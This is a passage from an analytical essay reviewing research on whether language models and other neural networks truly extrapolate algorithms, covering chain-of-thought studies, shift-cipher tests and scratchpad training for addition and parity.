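The first two rows closely resemble Marcus's example. In the first, every training query that includes a rotation also includes a shift, so the rule "if there is a rotation anywhere, rotate once and shift once" fits the training data as well as the real rule. Only 0.01% of the models' answers were correct, so they appear to have followed this shortcut almost every time. Zhao and colleagues trace the few correct answers to strings such as ANAN, where rotating and shifting give the same result. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible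 four-letter strings have this property, or about 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%.

When Zhao and colleagues tested length, models trained only on four-letter strings scored 100% on those and 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters. The models tended to add or drop letters to reach four. But training on a single length gives a model no evidence that length can vary, whereas the networks that extrapolated on addition problems had trained on a range of lengths. Zhao and colleagues saw some improvement when they packed the training text in a way that exposed the model to more lengths.

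They also tested changes in format by inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the query. For a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA3-8B, accuracy fell from 100% to 32.3% with 5% noise and to 1.1% with 30%. Some of this loss may have been unavoidable, since reasoning can't recover a deleted symbol.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning works near the training distribution and becomes a "brittle mirage" beyond it. They support this with a bound on the expected test error:

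test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data,

where B is the largest possible error on one example and Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the test distribution is from the training distribution. The bound guarantees low error when Δ is small, but it doesn't predict failure when Δ is large. If a network trains on sums of up to 16 digits and takes a test on 17-digit sums, the two sets don't overlap at all, so Δ = 1. The bound then allows an error of at least 2B, which is twice the maximum and so rules nothing out. It is the same for the networks that passed such tests as for those that failed.

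In a further experiment, adding examples of the missing combination at a ratio of about 0.00015 was generally enough for the model to learn it quickly. Zhao and colleagues take this as more evidence that the model depends on having seen the pattern. It could equally mean that the model had already learned most of what it needed, and that a few examples were enough to rule out the shortcut.

### Computation without a choice

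The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that the letter task isn't reasoning. He argues that reasoning involves choosing between approaches, and that reasoning models constantly change direction with phrases like "wait, what if we tried". He considers rotating letters computation, because there is only one thing to do at each step and so no wrong approach to abandon. He adds that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to show anything about large ones, and that the experiment doesn't compare the model with people, who also rely on templates and do badly outside their field.

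The objection about model size is now much weaker. The revised experiments include models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, which gave similar results, and two fine-tuned language models, LLaMA3-8B and the larger Qwen3-14B. On new combinations of familiar operations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.52% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%. When trained on two-step problems, both models scored 100% on two-step problems, 0% on one-step problems and less than 1% on three-step problems.

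These tests don't show how the same language models would do if someone explained the operations in plain English. The labels for the operations meant nothing to the models before fine-tuning, so they had to infer the meaning from examples that also fitted a shortcut. They failed to infer the intended rule, which is different from failing to follow a rule they understood. The original paper also gives an example in which a Google Gemini model worked out that 1776 was a leap year and then called it a normal one. The news site The Decoder tried this example on GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its article *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports that both answered correctly. One question is very little evidence, but it suggests that not all reasoning models made this mistake.

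Goedecke's main objection to the paper's conclusion seems right. A task that allows only one approach can't show whether a model would notice a bad approach and try another, so failing it is weak evidence about reasoning in that sense. The failure still matters, because a model that can't reliably combine two simple operations will struggle with any plan that needs them. But if rotating letters is mere computation, so is adding 100-digit numbers, and success at addition is no stronger evidence for reasoning than failure at letter rotation is against it. Goedecke was defending language models, but his distinction also supports the sceptics who say that learning an algorithm doesn't show any wider ability.

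### Skill bought with practice

The best-known argument for this view comes from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet separates skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. Efficiency depends on how much the system knew at the start (its priors), how much experience it needed, and how hard it was to generalise from that experience to the tasks. With unlimited priors or experience, a designer can build a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but hardly generalises.

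On Chollet's account, one has to discount a network's training data and any parts prepared in advance before giving it credit for extrapolating. Lee and colleagues' network started from 2 million correct sums, far more than a child needs, and parts of Tanneberg and colleagues' sorting system were built or trained in advance. The networks would still deserve some credit, since they solved problems larger than any in their training data. But extending addition to more columns is a fairly easy generalisation once a network treats columns alike.

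Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, applies a similar argument to benchmarks in general. He argues that people tend to assume a task that requires intelligence in humans also measures intelligence in machines. He points to many counterexamples in the history of AI, including playing chess and executing search and sorting algorithms. He compares benchmarks to IQ tests, where coaching raises a person's score but makes it a worse predictor of their performance on other tasks. Many of the failures he cites involve GPT-4, ChatGPT or older models, so they are weak evidence about current systems, but his argument about what a score can show doesn't depend on them.

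Chollet's definition also has critics. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the benchmark objection to Chollet's own test, the ARC-AGI series of abstract puzzles, which may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

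A sceptic could say of every test a machine passes that the competence belongs to the benchmark, and the view would then be impossible to refute. But Chollet's definition implies that some results would count against it. For example, researchers could train two networks of the same design to sort lists, one that has already learned to add and one that starts untrained. If the first needed far fewer examples, learning to add would have given it something more than addition.

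## The view that generalisation is a matter of degree

Lawrence Chan, an AI researcher, argued in June 2025 that it is a mistake to treat general reasoning as something a network either has or lacks, as both proponents and sceptics tend to do. He was criticising an Apple paper that took language models' failure on long puzzles as evidence of a basic limit on their reasoning, but his general argument doesn't depend on the details of that paper.

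### How far a heuristic reaches

According to Chan, anyone with limited computing power dealing with a complicated world relies on heuristics, or rules of thumb that have worked before. People catch balls without solving differential equations, and most mathematicians work by intuition rather than formal proof. Researchers who look inside trained networks often find that language models rely on heuristics too, but on this view that is not much of a criticism. Chan thinks the interesting question is how well the heuristics work on the problems we care about.

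He also suggests that generalisation can be the limit of memorisation. Given a few examples of a new task, a learner might memorise them, then pick up shallow heuristics, and eventually arrive at deeper ones that cover more cases. The online essay *Against LLM Reductionism* takes a similar position. It accepts that language models often just memorise or learn shallow patterns, but denies that they always do, citing small transformers that learned fully general algorithms for binary addition.

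Addition is an awkward example for Chan. A child who has memorised 8 + 6 = 14 might next notice that the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and later learn to carry. At each stage, the child gets more sums right than before. But carrying gives the right answer for numbers of any length, so the child's rule either is or isn't the addition algorithm. Degrees better describe how reliably someone applies the rule and how many other tasks they can do.

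Chan's comparison with people is about reliability. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With ten disks, the shortest solution takes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves. Chan says he almost certainly couldn't write them out without a mistake and would write a script instead. If general reasoning required flawless execution by hand, he would lack it.

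One could object that a person who slips at move 600 still knows the rule. Chan replies that leading language models can also explain the algorithm and write the program, which he takes as evidence that they understand the problem. Writing a program is a different ability from executing an algorithm, though, and Chan concedes that there may be a limit on how many hundreds or thousands of steps a language model can carry out by hand. He doesn't think this would be a limit on reasoning. Marcus disagrees about AGI, which he thinks should be able to do 13-digit arithmetic reliably. Chan accepts Marcus's use of the term, but cares more about whether models will surpass people at tasks like research, which doesn't require writing out 1,023 moves.

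### What a critic would have to show

Chan sees the Apple paper as the latest in some sixty years of claims about the fundamental limits of neural networks. In his telling, critics usually concede that networks do impressive things, show that they fail in a simple artificial setting, and conclude that the impressive things were an illusion. He asks three things of a good argument for a fundamental limit:

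- It should rest on a strong empirical trend or on a theorem that applies in practice, because many results on toy problems have failed to carry over to anything else.
- It should deal with the reasons people expect so much of language models, such as their fluent English, their ability to write code and their broad knowledge. If the limit doesn't show up there, the critic should explain why, and why it will matter later.
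- It should explain why the limit will survive further progress and the best efforts of researchers to remove it.

The multiplication failures that Dziri and colleagues found in 2023 don't meet the last demand, since later models multiply accurately. But hardly any experiment could meet it if we read it strictly, because only a proof could show that no future method will remove a weakness.

Chan doesn't seem to read it that strictly. He names some limits that he thinks could prove fundamental, including the unsustainable growth in training computation, models' sensitivity to the wording of a question, and their general unreliability. If reliability plateaued far below human level despite researchers' efforts, he would count that as a good reason to expect a dead end. So evidence could refute his position, but it would take years to arrive.

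His demands also apply only to people who claim a fundamental limit. A critic can make the more modest claim that some versions of a task are much harder for language models than others, and researchers can test that straight away.

### Twenty-five versions of one algorithm

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) make a claim of this modest kind in *Embers of Autoregression*. They reason that because language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text, their accuracy should depend on how common a task is in that text and on how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text, even if the task has only one correct answer.

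Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". The same algorithm decodes all 25 possible shifts, so we would expect a person who can decode one to manage the rest. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 ordinary news sentences at each shift. The prompt named the shift, included a worked example and asked for the answer directly.

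GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It got at least half right with a shift of 13, and less than 3% with each of the other 22 shifts. In a large sample of web text, 1, 3 and 13 are the most common shifts. Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. Other tasks gave similar results for GPT-4:

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
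|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making an acronym | from first letters | 76% | from second letters | 3% |
| Applying a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sorting words | alphabetical order | 80% | reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the rare one has no particular use. Reverse order is probably not harder in itself, because in a test with numbers GPT-4 scored 82% on one of ascending and descending order and 80% on the other. Those two orders are mentioned about equally often in web text, whereas alphabetical order for words is mentioned about 150 times as often as its reverse.

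GPT-4's performance doesn't track frequency perfectly. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the web sample, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents. That may well be true, but the same explanation could be given for any mismatch when the training data are secret.

### An owl where the text expects "own"

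The experimenters varied the probability of the answer by using three sets of sentences. The first contained ordinary news sentences. They made the second by replacing some words with grammatical but unlikely ones, and the third by shuffling the words of the second. With a shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on the ordinary sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy fell from 97% to 53%.

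McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor is how well the output accounts for the input, and the second is how probable the output is as text in general. In a cipher, only the correct message accounts for the input at all, so the first factor should settle the matter. But if a model has learned the first factor imprecisely, several candidate messages remain, and it will favour the one that is more probable as text. (They don't claim that a network actually calculates the two factors separately.)

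This explanation makes the idea of degrees more exact. A model that had learned the cipher perfectly would not use the second factor, while one that had learned nothing about it would use only that factor. Models can fall anywhere between these extremes. The explanation also predicts particular mistakes.

In one test, the experimenters replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with a similar but implausible one, then encoded the sentence. When a sentence described people building a bridge of their "owl", GPT-4 answered "own". Both models produced the plausible version more often than the correct one.

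At rare shifts, where the first factor should be least precise, GPT-4 sometimes answered with famous quotations. For example, it decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

The quotations also help in interpreting the scores, because under exact match a single wrong letter fails a long sentence, just as a single wrong digit fails a long sum. If errors were independent, a model that got 92.5% of letters right would decode only 2% of 50-letter sentences. GPT-4 could therefore have a fair amount of skill with a shift of 2 despite scoring 2%. One of its failures suggests that it does. When the correct answer was "Well, if they don't come, so be it", it answered "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it".

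With a shift of 10, however, GPT-4's errors were large. Its answers were on average 68.4 single-character edits away from the correct sentence, compared with 3.4 for a shift of 13. So GPT-4's skill in 2023 was close to what the sceptics describe, a skill tied to particular versions of a task, at least when it had to answer directly. When the experimenters let it write out intermediate steps, its accuracy rose substantially, but it still did best on the common shifts.

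GPT-4 was also poor at judging which questions were hard for it. McCoy and colleagues asked it to rate fifteen questions that it had just answered wrongly, on a scale from 1 (easy) to 10 (hard), and it gave every one a 1. This matters for Chan's comparison with people, because someone who believed that 1,023 moves were easy would see no reason to write a script.

### From GPT-4 to o3-mini

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, extended the tests to three more models. Anthropic's Claude 3 decoded some of the rare shifts well, which suggests a more general method than GPT-4's, but it still did noticeably better with a shift of 13. We would expect this kind of intermediate result on Chan's view. A model that had only memorised the common shifts would fail on all the others, while one that executed the algorithm reliably would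 do equally well on every shift.

OpenAI's o1 was a bigger change, because OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested a preview of o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It did about equally well on common and rare versions of the original tasks. But on shift ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable.

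o1 might have scored similarly on common and rare versions only because the tests had become too easy, so the experimenters made two of them harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", so that sorting them required comparing later letters, o1 was substantially better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the hidden message was improbable, o1 decoded it better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

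The number of tokens o1 used before answering was another measure of difficulty. The model made acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens for the second letters. For three of the five pairs of tasks, though, the token counts were almost identical.

*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), a study of how to write better prompts, comes closest to a more recent repeat. It tested models on 25 encoded words at each of the 25 shifts, 625 words in all. When asked simply to reason step by step, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44.2% of the words, GPT-4o 79.5%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini 98.4% at its highest effort setting. Since 22 of the 25 shifts are rare, o3-mini must have decoded almost all the words at rare shifts too.

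This is good evidence that the gap between common and rare shifts has nearly closed for at least one reasoning model. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of improbable answers, because Chen and colleagues used single seven-letter words, all from the most probable group, and o1 had already scored 92% when the answer was probable. The newest models they tested also date from early 2025. We don't know whether current models still have trouble with improbable sentences, and if they make very few errors of any kind, finding out will require harder tests.

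Scores like these also call for caution because they can depend on the prompt. A prompt that told o3-mini to choose a strategy first cut its score from 98.4% to 24.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to answers in the wrong format. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that o3-mini couldn't decode ciphers.

### Can a graded answer be wrong?

The obvious objection to Chan's view is that it can excuse any failure. Its defenders can attribute any success to heuristics that reach far and any failure to heuristics that don't reach far enough yet. McCoy and colleagues raise a similar worry about comparing models with people. Any error can look like evidence that a model is merely somewhat worse than a person, even if the two work in different ways.

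Proponents can reply that a graded view still predicts where failures will occur. The Embers experiments could have contradicted those predictions. GPT-4 might have done as well with a shift of 2 as with 3, or much worse at sorting numbers in descending order than in ascending order. It might have replaced "owl" with random words rather than with "own". These predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike the bare statement that generalisation comes in degrees.

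They don't favour Chan over the sceptics, however. Dziri and colleagues also expect models to do better on familiar material, because they think models piece together fragments of calculations from their training data. The change over time does favour Chan. GPT-4 could handle three shifts of the same cipher and o3-mini could handle nearly all of them. Anyone who draws a strict line between real and fake reasoning has trouble saying at which model the reasoning became real.

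The comparison with people also needs more evidence. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people would make the "owl" mistake too, but would be much less sensitive to which shift they had to use. They didn't test people on these tasks.

A harder problem for Chan is that generality has no single scale. The maze network that Knutson and colleagues tested generalised well to much larger mazes but rather badly to mazes with different layouts. Saying that such a network generalises "to some degree" isn't very informative without also saying to what kind of change.

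## How much of the algorithm scratchpad training supplies

To teach a network to add long numbers, an experimenter can write out every step of column addition and train the network to reproduce the steps. If the network then adds numbers longer than any in its training data, it has clearly learned something, but the experimenter worked out the procedure. Proponents and sceptics disagree about how much credit the network deserves. That depends on which parts of the algorithm the written steps contain and which the network still has to learn.

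### Adding 29 and 57 line by line

Nye and colleagues trained language models on examples that a program generated. Given the question 29 + 57, for instance, the model has to write four lines and then the answer, 86.

| Line to write | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | The two numbers, with no carry yet |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | 9 + 7 = 16, so write 6 and carry 1 |
| , 8 6 C: 0 | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, with nothing to carry |
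| 0 8 6 | The last carry goes in front |

These lines let the network work on one column at a time, with everything it needs in the line above. Without them, it would need the carry before it wrote the 8. Training also corrects the network at every step instead of only at the answer. Finally, each step ends in a definite symbol. Even if the network gives other digits a little probability, it still writes 6, so small errors don't build up as they did in some of Tanneberg and colleagues' long sorts.

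The scratchpad therefore supplies the order of the columns, the idea of a carry and a place to write it. The network still has to learn the 200 single-column sums, copy the remaining digits and find the right digits to work on. Many of the failures below seem to come from trouble with this last task.

Nye and colleagues took models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters, already trained on general text, and fine-tuned them on 100,000 sums of 1 to 8 digits. With the scratchpad, models above a certain size could solve new sums in this range, while even the largest model failed without it. On sums of 9 and 10 digits, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, and those with one improved steadily with size. The scratchpad models did extrapolate to longer sums, but only by one or two digits.

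The same idea helped with other tasks. To evaluate −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, the model writes the value of each term and then the total. To execute a Python program, it writes each line as the program reaches it, followed by the current values of the variables.

| Task | How the model learned it | Direct answer | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | A few examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
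| Polynomials | Fine-tuning | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Simple artificial programs | A few examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
| Simple artificial programs | Fine-tuning | 20% | 41.5% |
| Programs written by people | Fine-tuning on 374 tasks | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| Programs written by people | Fine-tuning on 17,000 more programs | 5.1% | 17.3% |

(The 26.5% depends on lenient scoring. The model kept giving the final value under the wrong variable name, and strict scoring would have put it near zero.)

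With little training data, writing out the steps of real programs hurt performance, perhaps because the model had to learn what each Python operation does as well as the format. The language model itself generated the 17,000 extra programs, and an ordinary Python interpreter supplied the correct steps. Adding two more collections of program data raised the score to 26.6%.

Nye and colleagues also took models that had learned addition with the scratchpad and trained them further to give the answer directly. They found no significant benefit from the earlier scratchpad training, so it doesn't seem to have taught the models a way of adding that they could use without writing out the steps.

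### The same steps in training and in a prompt

The extrapolation to 10 digits suggested that scratchpads might help models handle longer inputs in general. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on two tasks simpler than addition. In parity, the model reads a string of bits and determines whether the number of 1s is odd. In variable assignment, it reads a short program in which every line sets a variable to true or false, and gives the value of the last variable.

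The researchers first fine-tuned versions of Google's LaMDA model, ranging from 244 million to 64 billion parameters, to answer directly. The parity models were trained on strings of 10 to 21 bits and tested on strings of 3 to 40 bits. The other models were trained on programs of length 3 to 8 and tested on programs up to length 19. Models of every size were nearly perfect on the training lengths and got rapidly worse beyond them. Making the model about 260 times larger hardly changed this.

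Fine-tuning on scratchpads failed in much the same way. When a string was longer than any in training, the models made mistakes even in the first few steps, which they did well on shorter strings. A model that had learned to take the next bit and update the running parity should get the first ten steps right however many bits follow. Anil and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't learned to pick out the relevant bit when there were extra ones around it. Padding the examples, so that the total length and the distances between symbols stayed within the range seen in training, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

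Giving the model the steps in a prompt worked far better than fine-tuning. Anil and colleagues rephrased parity as a story about flipping a coin and showed a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters a few short worked examples, without fine-tuning it. After seeing examples with three flips, the model could write out a correct solution for a problem with 20. Its accuracy fell much more slowly with length than that of the fine-tuned models, and its ability to handle longer problems improved with model size.

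The model can't have learned what flipping a coin does from a handful of examples. It had presumably learned that from ordinary text, along with the more general habit of continuing a pattern to the end of a list. The prompt showed it which pattern to continue. This is some evidence for a general skill that the experimenters didn't supply.

But the improvement in length extrapolation was limited to steps the model already found easy. Adding worked examples to the prompt during fine-tuning helped a lot on coin flips but made little difference on variable assignment, where the original model did poorly. Anil and colleagues suspected that the model extrapolates when it can draw on a skill from pretraining, but not when it has to learn the skill during fine-tuning. They tested this by rewriting the prompt in an artificial style that the original model couldn't follow, and length extrapolation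 was poor again after fine-tuning. They regarded their explanation as a hypothesis that needed more work, which seems right because it rests on two tasks and one check.

### Ways of writing down parity

Although scratchpad fine-tuning failed on parity, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) showed in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that transformers can learn the procedure from short strings if the steps are in a suitable format. The researchers trained their models from scratch. Without a scratchpad, the models did no better than chance on strings five or more bits longer than the training strings.

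In the new format, a letter precedes each bit, so 00110 becomes a0 b0 c1 d1 e0. The network then writes

+ c − d +

where + means that the number of 1s so far is even and − means that it is odd. It starts at even, finds a 1 at c, finds another at d and ends at even. After training on strings of up to 30 bits, some networks were perfect on 50-bit strings. After training on up to 40 bits, all of them were.

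The letters probably explain much of the difference between the two results. A network that has just written c can look for the same letter in the question and continue from there, whereas Anil and colleagues' models had to find their place by position. But the two experiments also used different networks and training methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the letters. In their own experiments, Zhou and colleagues compared several parity scratchpads and found that the formats they had judged harder for a transformer took longer to learn.

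A poorly designed scratchpad can be worse than none. Zhou and colleagues found that networks trained to name the most frequent symbol in a list extrapolated well when they answered directly. Adding steps that look natural to a person slowed training and reduced accuracy on longer lists, even when only the final answer counted. Zhou and colleagues argue that a scratchpad helps if it makes each next symbol easy for a transformer to compute, which they define precisely using RASP-L, a small programming language for transformers. The best-known way to make the symbols easier to compute is to unroll a loop, so that the model carries out a calculation with n successive steps by predicting one step at a time.

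Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, give a measure of how much a scratchpad simplifies a task. Suppose a network has to find the parity of the first k bits of a string at least twice that long. If it looks at only k − 1 of those bits, it knows nothing about the answer, because the last bit makes odd and even equally likely. Abbe and colleagues define the globality degree of a task as the smallest number of input symbols that, together with the overall count of each symbol, carry a usable amount of information about the answer. For this task it is k. If we write the bits as +1 and −1, a scratchpad can record the running product

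yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ × xᵢ,

and each new symbol then depends on only two earlier ones. The globality falls from k to 2, however large k is.

Low globality makes the steps learnable, but the network may still learn them in a way that works only at the training length. Abbe and colleagues connected 24 points into one or two loops and asked networks whether a path joined two of the points. The scratchpad followed the connections one at a time. Networks trained on paths of 6 steps quickly reached perfect accuracy at that distance but failed on paths of 12 steps, although the graphs were the same size. They had learned the number of steps as well as how to take them, much as the string-reversing controllers of Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues had learned to reverse direction after at most ten moves.

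The remedy was what Abbe and colleagues call an inductive scratchpad. If Q is the question and s[i] is the state after step i, the network learns a single function g with

s[i+1] = g(Q, s[i]).

While the network computes a new state, it has access only to the question and the latest state, and the positions are renumbered as if the earlier states had never been there. It therefore cannot distinguish step 12 from step 2, so it cannot learn to stop after six steps. With this change, it could follow the longer paths. On parity, networks trained on up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55. On addition, one version went from 10 digits to 18 and another from 4 to 26, though the second needed a rather unnatural input with random symbols.

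This clearly improves extrapolation, but it also means the experimenter supplies more of the algorithm, because knowing that only the latest state matters is part of understanding it. With an ordinary scratchpad, the network has to learn this on its own, and it failed to do so in the path task.

### Each line an edited copy of the last

Most of these formats suit one task. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, looked for one that would suit any algorithm. They started from the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. After each step, the tape is the same as before except for a small change. Any algorithm a computer can run can therefore be written as a series of lines, each an edited copy of the one before. In their format, the sum 478 + 256 becomes:

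- 478+256
- 47i+25g (1,4)
- 4h+2f (1,34)
- e+c (0,734)
- 734

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the column the network is working on. In the second line, i is 8 and g is 6. The brackets contain the carry, 1, and the part of the answer found so far, 4. The next line drops the finished column and moves one place to the left.

A transformer trained on sums of up to 50 digits got 98% of 100-digit sums exactly right. With similar formats, and again after training on up to 50 digits, it got about 97% right when multiplying 100-digit numbers by numbers of one or three digits. It also learned to carry out stochastic gradient descent, the method commonly used to train neural networks, to fit a simple formula to data. After training on up to 50 data points, it was more than 95% accurate on 80, with small rounding errors allowed.

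These results answer the complaint that scratchpads are a collection of tricks for addition, but they don't show that one network can run any algorithm. The recipe for writing the steps is universal, but somebody still has to apply it to each new task. The method also needed a special positional encoding that is good for copying, and results beyond the training lengths varied a lot between training runs.

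Hou and colleagues came closest to testing arbitrary algorithms when they used ten randomly generated Turing machines. Transformers trained on tapes of up to 50 symbols predicted the next state almost perfectly on tapes two to three times as long. But each transformer was tested on the same machine it had trained on and had to predict only one step. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that errors might accumulate over many steps, and that such long and cumbersome scratchpads may not be useful in practice.

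In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) got networks to extrapolate much further by letting them move around their own notes. They worked mainly with state space models, which, like the older LSTM, have a fixed-size memory. They prove that such a model, even with a chain of thought, must eventually fail on tasks such as long addition, where the number of possible answers keeps growing. So they gave the models an external memory with pointers. A model can create a pointer, move it one place left or right and read the symbol there, but it has to do the arithmetic itself.

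A state space model called Mamba, trained on sums of up to 5 digits, solved 1,000-digit sums perfectly. Trained on multiplication with up to 10 digits in the longer number, it was also perfect when that number had 1,000 digits. On logic puzzles that require working through a network of AND and OR operations, it extrapolated from 10 operations to 1,000 with 98% accuracy. The transformers in the same experiments extrapolated poorly or not at all. On the Tower of Hanoi, Mamba extrapolated only from 8 disks to 12, with 49% accuracy in the best of ten runs, though this increased the length of the answer from 255 moves to 4,095.

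For these tasks, the experimenters wrote programs that produced a record of every thought, pointer movement and output, and trained the models to reproduce it. When they left out the written thoughts or the memory tool, the addition models showed little or no length extrapolation. Malach and colleagues also prove that a simple learning method can extend any computable task of this kind to arbitrary lengths, but the theorem assumes training records made specially for the task. It guarantees that a suitable set of steps exists but doesn't show how to find them.

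In a further experiment, models learned to fix a bug that ran through several files of a program. Some of the records they imitated came from another language model, a coding model that had fixed the bug. Mamba did worse than a transformer of similar size on small programs, but held up better on programs with more files than any in training. Nobody had to specify an algorithm, although the experimenters told the coding model exactly what the bug was and how to fix it, and kept only its shorter successful attempts.

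The network deserves very little credit for finding the algorithm, but it does deserve credit for learning to execute it. Anil and colleagues' fine-tuned models also had every step spelled out, and they failed. A network that generalizes from 5 digits to 1,000 has learned to apply the steps in a way that doesn't depend on length, which no training example could show it.

### Correct and corrupted steps

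The discussion so far has assumed that the content of the steps matters. One way to test this is to teach a network the intermediate states without letting it write them. *ORION* (Gokul and Meher, 2026) added small extra outputs to a transformer and trained them to predict the exact state after each step from the network's internal activity. In one task, the network reads a series of folds in a sheet of paper and predicts where the holes will be after the folded sheet is punched. It was trained on up to 4 folds and tested on 5 to 8.

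ORION's abstract attributes success on longer series of folds to state supervision, but the detailed results show that most of the improvement came from a different positional encoding, RoPE. A plain transformer solved 2.1% of the longer problems. State supervision alone raised this to 2.6%, RoPE alone raised it to 65.1%, and using both raised it to 66.7%. The pattern was the same on a second task, shifting the rows and columns of a grid. The contribution of state supervision grew to 8.2 percentage points in the largest network tested, so it may matter more at larger sizes.

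Gokul and Meher also trained networks on random, shuffled or otherwise damaged states, and report that these did far worse than networks trained on the correct ones. On the hardest version of the grid task, networks trained on damaged states scored between 3.4% and 5.2%, while the network trained on correct states with RoPE scored 22.5%. However, RoPE with no state supervision scored 22.4%. Another control, which trained for longer without damaged states, scored 5.0%, close to the 4.5% of the plain transformer without RoPE. The controls seem not to have used RoPE, in which case they are weak evidence about whether the states have to be correct.

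Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They trained transformers to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a search algorithm and then the path. Models trained on corrupted search records, which had nothing to do with the maze being solved, found correct paths about as often as models trained on the right records, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Even models trained on correct records sometimes gave a correct path after an invalid search.

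If a network does equally well with meaningless steps, its success isn't evidence that it learned to follow meaningful ones. This result fits what Dziri and colleagues found in multiplication, where many correct answers had mistakes in their intermediate steps. It seriously undermines the use of a sensible-looking chain of thought as proof of the reasoning behind an answer.

I don't think it extends to every scratchpad, though. A path through a maze is a list of moves, so the network gets a fresh pass through its layers for each move even if the earlier text is useless. In parity, the answer is a single symbol, so if the running parities were meaningless, the network would have to work out the answer from the whole string at once, which networks without a scratchpad failed to do on longer strings. Malach and colleagues also counted a long sum as correct only if the whole record was right,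 so their 1,000-digit results can't include correct answers that followed incorrect working.

A more direct test is to change a step while the network is writing. In the scratchpad for 29 + 57, an experimenter could replace the carry of 1 with 0. A network that uses its written steps should then answer 76. If it still answers 86, it got the answer in some other way.

### Steps that nobody wrote

The dispute over how much of the algorithm scratchpad training supplies would be much easier to settle if networks found their own steps. The addition controllers built by Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues are an early example. They discovered how to move across the columns on their own, though they used a reading head designed for such problems.

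Theory suggests that this will be hard for transformers trained from scratch. Abbe and colleagues consider training that depends only on the final answer and leaves the scratchpad's contents unconstrained. For a version of their path problem, they prove that, under certain assumptions, a network trained this way does not learn to do even slightly better than guessing in any reasonable time as the problems get larger. They conjecture that the same is true of every task with growing globality. Extra room for writing doesn't help if the network gets no signal about which first step is useful.

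The theorem doesn't cover training that starts with small problems and works up to larger ones, as the controllers' training did. It also assumes that training starts from random weights, so it doesn't apply to a language model already trained on millions of worked solutions. Nye and colleagues suggested in 2021 that reinforcement learning could teach such a model to use a scratchpad without supervision, by rewarding correct answers and favouring short working. They hoped the skill would transfer, so that a model could use what it had learned from long addition to evaluate polynomials.

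Reasoning models such as o1 are trained in broadly this way, but we can't tell how much of their step format originated in that training, because column addition is already in many textbooks.

A better test would use newly invented algorithms. The model would train only on short problems and their answers, develop its own format for the steps, and then be tested on problems ten or a hundred times longer. If one model could do this for several unrelated algorithms, the objection that the experimenter supplied the procedure would no longer apply. If each algorithm needed a new format designed by a person, the sceptics would be right that scratchpad training teaches networks to carry out procedures people have already worked out.

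## How much the architecture supplies, and which tasks extrapolate

An experimenter can also supply part of an algorithm without writing out any steps, by building it into the network. Bansal and colleagues did this with a block that treats every part of a maze alike. Knowing which tasks ordinary transformers can extrapolate on, and what help they need with the others, makes it easier to judge how much such designs contribute.

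### Positions that training never reached

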